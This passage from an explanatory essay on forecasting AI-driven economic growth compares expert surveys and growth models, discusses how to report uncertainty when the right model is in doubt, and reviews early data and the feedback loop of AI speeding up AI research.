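Cunningham studied published forecasts, which include the extremes, and argues that much of their range comes from different assumptions about AI capability. Karger and colleagues surveyed people who mostly hold less extreme views, and gave them all the same scenarios. This removed much of the difference in capability assumptions, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about the effects of a given level of capability.

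Neither approach shows how forecasters at the two extremes would answer each other's questions. The exchange between Benjamin Jones and Davidson comes closest. They gave very different estimates of the gain from automating half of all tasks, which is a disagreement about economics, but they also disagreed about whether AI would ever do nearly all tasks.

The survey is the better evidence about why typical economists disagree with one another, because it separates the two questions directly and its result for these economists does not depend on the cap. It is weaker evidence about why their forecasts differ from those of people who expect explosive growth. The most informative number for that dispute is the economists' forecast of 3.5% growth under rapid progress. They would not expect explosive growth even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Agreement about the speed of AI progress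 would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved, unless the economists lowered their forecasts because they assumed that important tasks would remain for people.

Karger and colleagues divided economists by whether they gave rapid AI progress a higher or lower probability than the median economist did. The higher-probability group forecast slightly faster growth, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped substantially.

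### Whether views have moved

Earlier surveys asked different questions, which makes it hard to trace a change in opinion. In a 2024 paper, Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. That forecast is about capability and implies nothing definite about growth. In 2025, the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed about the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size. The poll recorded whether they agreed with general statements, so it cannot show whether they expected an effect of 0.1 or 3 percentage points.

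A better comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts every month. In February 2026, its organisers gave the panel a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The table compares the median answers, with growth figures for 2045–2049.

| Group | Probability of rapid progress, main survey | Probability of rapid progress, LEAP | Overall growth, main survey | Overall growth, LEAP | Growth if rapid, main survey | Growth if rapid, LEAP |
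|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The economists on the panel considered rapid progress twice as likely as the economists in the main survey did. They also gave the slow scenario a median probability of 25%, compared with 40% in the main survey. The general public's estimates of the probability of rapid progress hardly differed between the two, at 20% and 19%.

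Growth forecasts differed less. For 2025–2029, the economists' median was 2.5% in both surveys. Their other answers would suggest this, because if rapid progress raises growth by one percentage point, making it ten percentage points more likely adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast growth half a percentage point higher, both overall and under rapid progress. The higher probability they gave to rapid progress could explain only a small part of the overall difference.

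Karger and colleagues treat the comparison as early evidence that experts have begun to expect faster AI progress. The panel answered four months after the main survey began, so recent advances in AI could have influenced its answers. But the two samples differed. LEAP recruited its economists by another method, and 30 of the 68 who originally joined worked at top-50 economics institutions. The difference in answers might therefore reflect who took part rather than a change of mind. The superforecasters' results are also mixed, because those on the panel gave rapid progress higher odds than those in the main survey but expected less growth from it in the late 2040s.

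The panel added 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. They gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 15%, lower than the panel's economists did. But they expected such progress to bring growth of 5.5% in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 4.0%.

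## How to state a growth forecast when the model itself is in doubt

A forecaster who has compared the growth models and the surveys still has several incompatible predictions and no decisive reason to choose one. Publishing only the favourite prediction hides that doubt, and averaging them all into one number can hide it as much.

### Shocks, estimates and models

Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year around a fixed long-run average, and a forecaster wants to predict average growth over the next h years. Even if this description is correct, the forecast can go wrong in two ways. Booms and recessions may not cancel out over the period, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the long-run average, based on T years of data. The typical size of the combined error is

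σ · √(1/h + 1/T)

where σ measures how much growth fluctuates. For US GDP per person since the Second World War, σ is about 2.6 percentage points, according to Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*. With 68 years of data and a 75-year forecast, future shocks alone give a typical error of 0.30 points, while the full formula gives 0.44. A forecaster who treated the estimated average as exact would therefore state a range about 30% too narrow.

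The formula has no term for the possibility that the long-run average itself will change. To allow for that, a forecaster can give each of several models a probability. The total variance of the forecast is then

V = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ + Σ wᵢ · (mᵢ − m)²

Here wᵢ is the probability of model i, mᵢ is the growth rate it predicts on average, vᵢ is the variance around that prediction, and m is the weighted average of the predictions. An interval from a single model reflects only that model's v. If one model predicts 2.5% growth and another predicts 30%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and their probabilities are 90% and 10%, the gap between the models contributes 68 of a total variance of 69. Better estimates within either model would hardly reduce the total.

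Climate economists have the same difficulty. *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* estimates how warming would affect growth in different countries. The effect on Russia can look statistically significant when the calculation includes only uncertainty about how growth responds to temperature, but it stops being significant once the calculation also includes uncertainty about the climate.

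Davidson showed how much one modelling choice can change a forecast of explosive growth. In Roodman's model, the slow growth of recent decades is a run of bad luck, and growth quickly returns to the fitted curve. Davidson built an alternative that starts from the actual growth rate. He divided history into periods in which gross world product grew 1.6-fold and recorded how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. He then drew future changes at random from that record, giving recent ones more weight.

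In Davidson's alternative to Roodman's model, the median date for growth above 30% is 2093, 50 years later than in Roodman's and well outside its 80% range. Davidson's model also gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes. Both models use the same history and assume that growth tends to rise with the size of the economy. Davidson does not take his exact dates seriously, and thinks his model probably gives too much weight to the current growth rate. He also chose to record changes in growth as ratios. If he had used percentage points, the model would have put explosive growth much later.

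### Long-range forecasts without AI

Statisticians have careful methods for forecasting growth decades ahead, but none of the main ones accounts for AI. Müller and Watson reasoned that only the slow movements in past growth are reliable evidence about average growth over the next 75 years, so they reduced 68 years of quarterly US data to an average and 12 numbers that describe the slow swings around it.

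If growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average, good and bad decades offset each other and the forecast range narrows as the horizon lengthens. If the average drifts, the range can widen. The data cover too short a period to show which is true, so Müller and Watson averaged over different degrees of drift. They also calculated a more cautious range, designed to hold up whatever the true degree of drift.

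*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) projects global growth per person to 2100, using an expert survey and a statistical method. The median is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The table shows the survey's range beside the US results.

| Forecast of yearly growth in GDP per person | Probability that the range contains the outcome | Range |
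|---|---|---|
| US, next 75 years, post-war data | 90% | 0.9% to 2.7% |
| US, next 75 years, post-war data, cautious version | 90% | −0.9% to 3.2% |
| US, next 75 years, data since 1901 | 90% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| World, 2010–2100, expert survey | 80% | 0.6% to 3.5% |

Over 75 years, these ranges lead to very different incomes. In the first row, the average American would be about twice as rich at the lower end and more than seven times as rich at the upper end. In the cautious version, income could halve or grow more than tenfold. Christensen and colleagues found considerably more uncertainty than studies of climate damage usually assume.

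*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) extended the approach to 113 countries, with data from 1900 to 2017. Its model has more than 800 parameters and lets world growth shift persistently. Information from other countries narrows each country's range, but the paper still describes the uncertainty about the next 100 years as very wide. According to an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a set of projections for estimating climate damage, the tails of the model's distribution were so wide that the raw results had to be censored before use.

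Even these wide ranges depend on the recent past. Müller and colleagues say they take the last century as a useful starting point for the next. A forecaster who expects AI to do most work would reject that premise, and more careful statistics could not justify it.

An average over many decades can also hide a short growth explosion. Suppose world income per person grows by 2% a year for 80 years and then by 30% a year for ten. Income would rise to about 67 times its starting level, but growth over the 90 years would average only 4.8% a year. Under a bell curve fitted to the survey by Christensen and colleagues, the chance of an average that high is less than 1%.

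### A one-in-ten chance of 30% growth

A mixture distribution combines several models in one forecast. In the simplest useful example, a forecaster gives a 90% chance to growth of 2.5% a year and a 10% chance to growth of 30%. The median is 2.5%, because more than half of the probability lies there. The mean is

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.25%

This forecaster could truthfully report either the median or the mean. Readers who saw only the median would think nothing unusual was likely, while those who saw only the mean would imagine an economy growing at twice its usual rate, which happens in neither scenario.

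The gap widens as growth compounds. After ten years, the economy is 1.28 times its present size in the slow scenario and 13.8 times in the fast one. The expected size is therefore 0.9 × 1.28 + 0.1 × 13.8, or about 2.5 times today's.

| Years ahead | Median size of the economy | Expected size | Share of the expected size that comes from the fast scenario | Steady growth that would give the expected size |
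|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 times today's | 2.5 times | 54% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.64 times | 20 times | 93% | 16% |
| 30 | 2.1 times | 264 times | 99% | 20% |

At a steady 5.25%, the economy would be only 1.67 times its present size after ten years. The expected growth rate is therefore different from the growth rate of the economy's expected size, and a forecaster who writes "on average" has to specify which they mean. Over 30 years, the expected size depends almost entirely on the less likely scenario, so halving that scenario's probability would nearly halve the expected size.

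Percentiles can miss the fast scenario altogether. If its probability were 9% instead of 10%, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would all be 2.5%. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents for these three percentiles.

### Which number for which decision

The median suits someone who wants to be as close as possible to the outcome and for whom errors in either direction cost the same. That describes a newspaper's forecasting competition better than most real decisions. An electricity company, for example, may lose more from having too few power stations than from having too many. The level of demand it should plan for is the percentile

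q = u / (u + o)

where u is the cost of each unit of shortage and o the cost of each unit of excess. If a shortage costs three times as much, the company should plan for the 75th percentile. In the example, that is still 2.5% growth. Planning for 30% becomes worthwhile only if a shortage costs more than nine times as much as an excess. The same forecast can therefore justify two very different building programmes.

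Public finance depends more on the lower tail. The US Congressional Budget Office uses 75-year growth forecasts to estimate whether the Social Security trust fund will run out of money, which is more likely if growth is slow. Climate planners are more concerned with the upper tail, since a larger economy may emit more carbon. A forecast that gives only a central figure of 2% would be unhelpful to both.

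The mean suits decisions in which gains and losses are proportional to the size of the economy. An investor who held a fixed share of world output and did not mind risk would care about the expected size, but few investors fit that description. Someone drafting a tax law that would apply only if growth exceeded 10% instead needs the probability of such growth and a forecast of wages and profits if it happens.

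### Averaging forecasters

Combining several people's forecasts raises the same problem as combining models. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. One method is to average their percentiles, which gives a median of 11% and an 80% range of 9.7% to 12.3%, even though both economists consider growth in that range practically impossible.

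Pooling the two economists' whole distributions gives each forecast half the probability. The 80% range then runs from 1.2% to 20.8%, with almost no probability in the middle. This represents their disagreement correctly, but the range would not show that gap without a chart.

Averaging percentiles works better than pooling when the forecasters have much the same model in mind and differ by small, partly accidental amounts. Pooling treats those accidental differences as real uncertainty, so the combined range can be too wide even when each forecaster's own range was about right.

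Christensen and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers, then averaged the experts' percentiles. Suppose nine of ten experts put their 90th percentile for growth at 3.5% and one puts it at 30%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers removes the dissenter's and gives an average of 3.5%. A plain average gives about 6%. Pooling the experts' probability distributions keeps the dissenter's 10% chance of growth above 30% as a 1% chance in the combined forecast. The choice of method mattered little in the actual survey, because no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. Davidson reports that using plain averages would have changed each percentile by less than 0.1 points.

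Karger and colleagues collected growth forecasts conditional on different scenarios, along with the probability of each scenario. This format also keeps the disagreement visible, because a reader who thinks the economists' odds of rapid progress are too low can change those odds and keep the economists' growth forecast for each scenario. The method fails if people understand a scenario differently. It also makes it easy to miscalculate the overall median, because conditional medians can't be averaged by probability the way conditional means can. In the mixture above, weighting the two medians by the scenario probabilities gives 5.25%, although the true median is 2.5%.

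### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson went further and estimated every step himself. In his 2021 report, he commits only to a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century, and he gives tentative figures for growth in gross world product per person in an appendix.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth above 30% for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | About 30% |
| No explosion, but growth above 5% for more than 20 years | About 8% |
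| Average growth of 1.5% to 5% | About 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% | About 40% |

Davidson's figures add up to 103% because he rounded them. He considers slow growth the most likely single outcome, which summaries of the report rarely mention. He expects falling population growth to reduce the supply of new ideas if AI does not replace researchers.

To reach 30%, he began with the chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely. He used three sources. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated when the necessary computing power would become affordable, and Davidson put the chance at 50% if her approach was right. A survey of AI researchers suggested 45%. His own earlier study, based on how often comparable technologies had succeeded, suggested 15%. He gave the three sources weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15:

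0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

He rounded this to 45%. He then gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three numbers gives 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point, which brings the total to about 28% before the final rounding.

The main advantage of this method is that anyone who disagrees with a step can replace it. The chance of explosive growth would be 11% if the estimate for the arrival of AI came only from Davidson's earlier study, and 43% if it were Cotra's own best guess of 70%. All the numbers date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so a forecaster today would probably revise at least the first step.

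A long chain of judgements can look more exact than it is. Davidson noticed that if he had estimated the last two steps together, he would have said 75% instead of 60%. He also wrote that on another day his overall figure of 30% might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. That range is more informative than the 30% because it shows how weakly the evidence constrains the estimate.

The weights forecasters give to different growth models also cannot come from the data alone, since much of the dispute over AI rests on people's views of history, as Fisher and Severini argue. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about current AI systems, yet one could give a growth model a weight of 5% and the other 50%.

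### Scenarios without probabilities

Some researchers think nobody should give such weights. They use the term deep uncertainty for situations where experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* warns that predictions from a small set of models and observations probably understate the true uncertainty. It recommends looking for "less precise domains of possible outcomes" instead of exact distributions. A government that trusts an overly precise forecast may build flood defences that turn out to be unnecessary or too low. If the next generation of models produces very different forecasts, the public may also stop trusting the science.

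*How the Invisible Hand is Supposed to Adjust the Natural Thermostat* takes a stronger position, quoting critics who consider it impossible to predict the future of complex economies accurately and who think better models help little with catastrophes whose probabilities are deeply uncertain. Even if we understood the climate completely, we would not know how societies would respond to it. Similarly, we could know exactly what AI systems will be able to do and still not know how firms, voters and governments will react.

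Planners who work without probabilities look for policies that do tolerably well in every scenario. One rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion preparing for explosive growth, and this would save $200 billion if the growth came. Its largest possible regret is the $10 billion spent unnecessarily if it prepares, and $190 billion in missed net savings if it doesn't, so the rule favours preparing.

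The rule gives that answer whether the chance of explosive growth is one in two or one in a million, so its answer depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't avoid judging how likely explosive growth is. Preparing is worth its expected cost only if the chance is above 5%, so a minister who rejects the plan but refuses to name a probability is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

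Scenarios without probabilities are still useful early on, when planners need to find out what would make a policy fail. A pension system that would collapse at 0.5% growth needs attention even if nobody can say whether the chance of such low growth is 5% or 20%. These scenarios are much less useful for dividing a limited budget among many possible dangers.

### When the expected value is infinite

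In the mixture above, the fast scenario dominated the expected size of the economy after 20 years. The same effect produces a paradox with Roodman's model, in which GWP almost certainly becomes infinite at a finite date and random shocks give it a tiny chance of doing so as early as next year. A forecaster who gives the model any weight at all, even one in a billion, therefore has an infinite expected GWP for every future year, whatever the other models forecast.

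The usual reply is that physics forbids infinite output. Roodman agrees and suggests reading the result as "directional", meaning that output could rise enormously or collapse. Davidson adds that in some models of explosive growth, output never becomes infinite.

A physical limit on output makes the expected value finite, but that value still varies widely with the assumed limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a growth explosion that stops at some maximum. If the maximum is 1,000 times today's output, the explosion adds ten times today's output to the expected total. If the maximum is a million times today's output, it adds 10,000 times today's output. Nobody knows the maximum to within a factor of a thousand, so the expected value depends mostly on a guess about physics.

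Another reply is that people care about their wellbeing, and extra income improves it less and less. A common formula sets the benefit of an income c times today's at

U = 1 − 1/c

Doubling income gives a benefit of 0.5, and even infinite income gives only 1. A 1% chance of infinite income is worth 0.01, the same as a guaranteed raise of about 1%. The formula uses the same preference for smooth consumption that Korinek and Suh assumed in their 18% growth scenario. With a weaker preference, the benefit may have no upper limit. For example, if the benefit rises with the logarithm of income, infinite income has infinite value and the paradox returns.

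Bounded utility therefore solves the problem only for someone who accepts the bound, and only for decisions about personal income. It doesn't help an engineer who needs to know the expected demand for electricity.

The third reply is that data on ordinary growth can teach us almost nothing about the probability of extreme growth. A bell curve fits the survey by Christensen and colleagues well, and it gives a chance of about 0.02% that average growth this century exceeds 6%. A curve with fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) can match the same median and 80% range, but it gives a chance of about 1%, nearly 50 times as high. It would be hard to tell from the survey answers which curve fits better.

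This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single expected value, including a low one. A forecaster who switches to a bell curve to avoid an infinite expected value is also making an assumption about the tail, one that almost rules out explosive growth. Giving the chance that growth will pass a few thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 30%, is safer. If readers need an expected value, the forecaster can add one and state the maximum growth rate it assumes.

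### Judging forecasts that take decades

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this within months. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2023) tried to check it for growth. They took data from 23 mostly developed countries, in most cases from the 1870s on, and simulated forecasts made between the world wars and later, using only the data available at each date. Then they counted how often the outcome fell inside each model's 68% range.

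For GDP growth, several models did well in the typical country, with ranges that contained the outcome about 68% of the time, but results differed considerably between countries. In a newer evaluation of ten economic variables, simple models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Deflating macroeconomics?*, 2026).

This is encouraging for ordinary forecasts, but the evidence is limited. A century of outcomes contains only two separate 50-year periods, and the 23 countries are not independent tests because wars and worldwide booms affect many of them at once. Most importantly, growth in the leading economies did not change permanently during the test period. The same methods would have performed much worse if Lunsford and West could have started their test in 1750.

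Müller and Watson tried to get around the shortage of data by using daily financial prices. They forecast the average over the next six months from about a year of data, the same proportion as forecasting the next 32 years from 65. For interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills, the 90% ranges from a model that assumed a fixed long-run average contained the outcome only 24% of the time. The ranges from their own method contained it 73% of the time, and those from the cautious version 85%. The simple model already included random shocks, so its failure came far more from wrongly assuming that the average did not drift. But good results on bond markets do not show that a method can predict a change in the economy like the Industrial Revolution.

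They also worked out what their method would have predicted in 1946. Using only the turbulent data since 1901, it would have given a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for US growth per person over the next 46 years. If forecasters had known how calm the post-war economy would be, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%, which lies in both ranges, so this one case cannot show whether the wider range was sensibly cautious or much too wide.

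Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check, because the most likely outcome barely favors one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gives explosive growth by 2100 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and a reader trusts both equally. If 75 years pass without explosive growth, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 48%, because both forecasters had called it unlikely. If explosive growth does happen, confidence in the first should rise to 91%.

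People's records on short-term questions help somewhat. Davidson notes that experts' 80% ranges usually contain the truth much less than 80% of the time, which is some reason to widen them. Christensen and colleagues warned their experts about overconfidence and gave them practice questions, but neither reliably cures it. The experts rated their own knowledge of long-run growth at only about six out of ten. A good record of forecasting next year's GDP is stronger evidence that someone is honest about uncertainty than that they know how likely the economy is to change fundamentally.

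Nobody can score a forecast of growth conditional on rapid AI progress if progress turns out to be slow, so a forecaster who exaggerates the effects of an unlikely scenario will usually escape any penalty.

### What to publish

Official forecasts often include little information about their uncertainty. For example, the US Social Security Administration projects economic growth and other variables up to 75 years ahead, mostly without formal measures of uncertainty, according to NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*.

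Adding a range improves a forecast, but the range may still mislead when the model is in doubt. To make the earlier mixture more realistic, suppose growth has a standard deviation of one point in the slow scenario and ten points in the fast one. The table shows how the overall forecast changes with the weight on the fast scenario.

| Probability of the fast scenario | Median growth | 90th percentile | Mean growth | Chance of growth above 10% |
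|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 5.25% | 9.8% |
| 12% | 2.7% | 20% | 5.8% | 11.7% |

Nobody can tell a probability of 10% from one of 12%, but that increase more than triples the forecast's 90th percentile while hardly moving the median. A newspaper could therefore report a dramatic change of opinion or none, depending on whether it followed the 90th percentile or the median.

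Stating the weight on each model and the forecast under each one is more useful than giving either summary. In this example, the forecaster would publish a 90% chance of a scenario where growth is probably between 1.2% and 3.8%, and a 10% chance of one where it is probably between 17% and 43%. Readers can calculate the rest and see which part they disagree with. The forecaster should also say whether the numbers refer to one country or the world, total output or output per person, and one year or an average over many.

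A forecast should give ranges for the weights, like Davidson's 15% to 60%, and for the tails on both sides, including the chance that output falls. It should also assign some probability to none of the listed models being right. Davidson did something like this when he lowered his confidence in AI-driven growth from 90% to 80%, because existing theories might not apply to an economy in which machines can replace all workers.

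Finally, a forecaster can say in advance which observations would change the weights on the models, and by how much. To update, the forecaster multiplies the odds on a model by how many times as likely the observation is under that model as under its rival. If the fast scenario has a probability of 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. An observation four times as likely under the fast scenario would raise the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Writing down the factor of four before the data arrive makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. It also helps two forecasters find out whether they disagree about the future or only about what would count as evidence.

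## What new data could tell the forecasts apart

All the forecasts concern GDP, but GDP data reveal a change in growth slowly. Suppose AI permanently raises average growth by Δ percentage points, while growth in a single year typically differs from its average by σ points. The average of n years then has a typical error of σ/√n. The rise exceeds twice that error, a common standard for statistical significance, after

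n = (2σ/Δ)² years

If σ were 2 points, a one-point rise would take 16 years to detect. With Müller and Watson's estimate of about 2.6 points for US GDP per person since the Second World War, it would take 27 years.

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Years to detect, σ = 2 | Years to detect, σ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | About 3,300 | About 5,500 |
| 1 point | 16 | 27 |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 7 | 12 |
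| 10 points | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Goldman Sachs expected its boost to last ten years. With σ at 2.6 points, it would end before GDP data alone could confirm it.

A rise in growth is harder to detect than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that good and bad years are independent, that the whole boost arrives at once and that the old average is known. Estimating that average from eighty years of post-war data leaves an error of about 0.3 points. With this error included, a one-point rise takes about 41 years to detect, and a rise smaller than about 0.6 points could never be detected. GDP data could therefore show that Acemoglu's estimate is much too low, but could not confirm that it is right.

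Growth ten percentage points above normal would stand out within a year, but the increase might build up gradually. Suppose AI adds 0.25 points to annual growth in the first year and its contribution doubles every two years. Its contribution would average less than 0.6 points a year over the first five years. Even if growth followed that path exactly, the five years of data would be only about 1.15 times as likely under the fast scenario as under no change. The rise would become statistically significant in the tenth year, and growth would pass 30% in the fifteenth. Anyone who wants more than five years' warning would need data other than GDP.

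### Productivity, capital and investment

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed several earlier signs. His model describes an economy that accelerates as capital, including computers, replaces labour. If the US were on that path, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be growing, investment goods should be getting cheaper relative to wages at an increasing pace, and the stock of capital should be rising relative to output. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that productivity, the price of investment goods and the stock of capital did not follow the predicted pattern. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions, and the other two implied that growth would take a century or more to pass 20% a year.

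Nordhaus ran his tests before generative AI existed, and two of them look slightly different now. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that US labour productivity outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. It also reports that labour's share of business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

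The faster productivity growth began three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused all of it. It is also slower than the 2.7% to 3.0% a year of the computing boom, which proved temporary. Acemoglu's forecast implies almost no change from the earlier rate, while Goldman Sachs's implies growth of about 3% once firms use AI widely. Forecasts of explosive growth imply that the rate will reach 3% and keep rising. The figures so far are consistent with all three.

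Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is an annualised rate, so productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026 it rose by 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the same quarter a year earlier, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) gave an annualised quarterly rate of 4.9% and a yearly rate of 1.9%.

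Revisions add further noise. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026) put annualised growth at 1.4%, and the Bureau raised this to 2.1% three months later. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau had raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% because of lower estimates of hours worked and one new quarter of data. That increase is about three times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

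The fall in labour's share fits the theory of explosive growth, in which machines eventually earn nearly all income. But the share can also fall because firms gain market power, and the 47% that does not go to labour includes profits, depreciation and some taxes as well as the return on machines. If research is fully automated and ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth accelerates once capital's share passes about 68%, which leaves 32% for labour. If labour's share fell by one point a year from its current 53%, it would reach 32% in about 21 years.

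Data on AI investment would give a quicker test. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Spending cannot keep pace with that for long. If an economy put 1% of its output into AI and tripled the amount every year, it would need more than its entire output in the sixth year. Cheaper chips or faster economic growth would postpone that limit. A forecaster of explosive growth expects AI to earn enough to pay for its own expansion, whereas a sceptic expects investors to lose patience before that happens.

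*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors still pay for most of their spending. The investment boom therefore shows what investors expect, and it would look the same if it were a bubble. Local opposition could slow construction regardless of the returns on investment. Developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

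### Adoption and scientific output

If slow adoption is holding growth back, surveys of firms should show when that obstacle is weakening. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that, in Census Bureau data, fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. The trend in adoption matters more than its current level. If AI spread quickly from technology and finance into healthcare, that would suggest licensing and liability rules are weaker barriers than sceptics think. Stalled adoption in healthcare would suggest the opposite.

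A firm can use AI without producing more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is just under half a percentage point a year, well above Acemoglu's estimate and about a third of Goldman Sachs's. They expected output to rise by only 0.8%, which implies slightly fewer workers.

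AI Frontiers also suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and electricians' pay does not, AI is taking over only the kind of work Acemoglu calls easy. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably moving into harder work too. The gaps had not shrunk by May 2026.

Explosive growth also requires faster discovery outside AI. AI Frontiers found no upturn in US patents per researcher and no shortening of the time regulators take to approve drugs. These measures respond late, since years can pass between an idea and a patent or an approved drug. Patent measures can also rise for reasons other than AI-driven discovery. AI Frontiers would count a rise in patents per research dollar as a sign of such discovery, but Fort and colleagues found that this ratio was already rising before generative AI. AI also makes patent applications cheaper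 to write, so their number could grow without any more discoveries. A better sign of AI-driven discovery would be research output that grows with the computing power a laboratory uses instead of with its staff.

### AI's part in AI research

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear first in AI research, where programmers already use the systems they build. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could make AI progress keep speeding up even without more researchers or a larger supply of chips.

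The loop they study has three links. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

where r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point, and c is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

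They use 6.5 for c, from the historical relation between training compute and scores. They use 1 for r, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to keep going. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, and if those points are enough to double research effort, the extra research doubles efficiency again.

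Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same period to reach it.

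Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only one input to research. In another survey, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared decisions about how to proceed with AI research, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. An average over 16 points would hide such a change. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.3 times as productive, the last eight must have roughly tripled their productivity to reach a fourfold gain.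 That tripling works out to about 15% per point, which is close to the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the next table shows the threshold each implies if nothing else in the calculation changes.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
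| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% would be above the threshold and the conclusion would reverse. The error could also be in the other direction, because if research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's figure suggests, then r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is not yet strong enough is therefore only a reasonable best guess.

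A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI progress. With e at 9%, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. In the same model, AI progress would eventually settle at more than twice its rate without the loop, although it would not keep accelerating.

AI companies could greatly reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and how much computing power their recent models needed. They could also give randomly chosen teams a newer model and compare their results with those of teams using the old one. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

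### Why capability scores are not enough

Rising test scores are the most plentiful evidence about AI, but forecasters can accept the same scores and still disagree about growth. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Higher scores would not refute that forecast, because it already assumes very capable AI.

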